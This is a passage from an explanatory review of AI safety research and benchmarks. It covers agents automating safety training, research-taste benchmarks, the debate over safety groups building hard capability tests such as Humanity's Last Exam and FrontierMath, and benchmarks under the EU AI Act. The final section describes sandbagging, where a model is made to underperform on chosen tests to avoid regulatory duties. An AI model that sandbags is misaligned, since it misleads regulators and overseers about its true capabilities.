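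In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it produced a training set of roughly 2,400 examples, which raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. Anthropic's released version, after its full safety training, scored 72%. The 65% score is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit. The released model's training covered much more than these ten problems, so the seven-point gap probably understates the difference between the two versions.

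Chen and colleagues name several ways this approach could fall short. Agents have no score to improve if a failure is new or too rare for a benchmark. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and an agent that needs days for each experiment can't try 150 methods in a weekend. Capability work usually gives faster feedback, so automated research could speed up both capability and safety progress and still leave safety further behind.

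### Judging ideas before there are results

Much safety research has no test that returns a score in half an hour, so somebody has to decide which projects deserve months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models can make such decisions by showing them 92 pairs of research proposals and asking which one experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human.

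Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing, if at all, but it is clearly below the human score.

The human figure also has weaknesses. To get consistent answers, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the judgements they felt strongly about, so people would probably agree less often on an ordinary pair of proposals. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

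*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with human researchers' papers from 2026. The proposals often involved the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete plans. A score based on resemblance would penalise a brilliant idea that nobody else had, but when experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the ideas that no human paper shared did worst. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

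These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents beat experienced researchers, and with TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than people did. The difference is probably that the models in those two studies got results as they worked and could drop a bad idea, while in TASTE and *IdeaTaste* they had to judge an idea in advance. If so, AI agents will speed up safety research mainly where a good benchmark already exists, and people will still have to decide what to measure.

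### Should safety researchers build capability tests?

Some of the hardest capability tests come from groups whose stated concern is safety or informing the public. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions come from specialists in many subjects, and the builders accepted only questions that leading models had got wrong. Those models scored below 10% on the finished exam.

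Critics within the safety community object that developers use hard tests to make their systems more capable, so anyone who builds one is helping them. The harm depends on how developers use the test. Practising on similar questions might make a model generally more capable, or might only teach it trivia. Even in the second case, engineers can use the scores to learn which training methods work. If models memorise the answers, the test no longer helps developers, but nobody else can learn anything from it either.

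The critics also argue that somebody will build such tests anyway, and that safety researchers could spend their limited time on work that no company has a reason to do. This is close to the advice in *Safetywashing*, whose authors included Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety.

Defenders of hard capability tests reply that governments need to know how close AI is to helping with bioterrorism or cybercrime, or to automating AI research. Without such tests, they argue, governments would find out only when it happened. Humanity's Last Exam similarly says that scientists and policymakers need a common reference point for discussing risks and possible rules. It also keeps some questions private to check whether developers have overfitted to the public ones.

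The argument that somebody else would build the test weakens the case for building it as well as the case against. If a company would have built an equally good test and published the results, the safety group has done little harm but also little good. The group makes a real difference when the company would have kept its results to itself, but in that case its test gives competitors more help as well as providing more information.

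The two sides are closer on tests of specifically malicious skills. A company can't easily advertise a high score in weapon-making, so it has little reason to optimize for such a test, and keeping the questions private reduces the risk further. Humanity's Last Exam is harder to defend. Developers want a high score on it because it is broad and academic, but a government learns little about bioterrorism from whether a model can translate an ancient inscription. Tests of automated AI research are the hardest case, because developers badly want the ability that governments most need to watch.

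Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch then disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this.

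Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The separate set is the better safeguard, because outsiders can't check a verbal promise. Even if OpenAI kept its word, it could run each new version of a model on the problems and choose the one that scored highest.

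Epoch could not have produced several hundred expert problems without a large budget, and few organisations other than AI companies will pay for such work. Public funding would remove the conflict of interest, but not the objection that a published score gives every developer a target. It is unclear how much developers need such targets, since by 2026 they were testing their models on famous unsolved problems that mathematicians had posed long before anyone worried about benchmarks.

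### Benchmarks in European law

Some benchmark scores now have legal consequences. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, explains that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce the risks. The Act has separate rules on accuracy and security for "high-risk" systems, such as software for selecting job applicants.

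This gives a developer hoping to avoid the extra duties a reason to prefer a low score, whereas on a leaderboard it wants the highest score it can get. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model underperform on chosen tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The Act as adopted in 2024 partly addresses this, because it also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can't lower that number by having the model give wrong answers. But the number is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the presumption doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.
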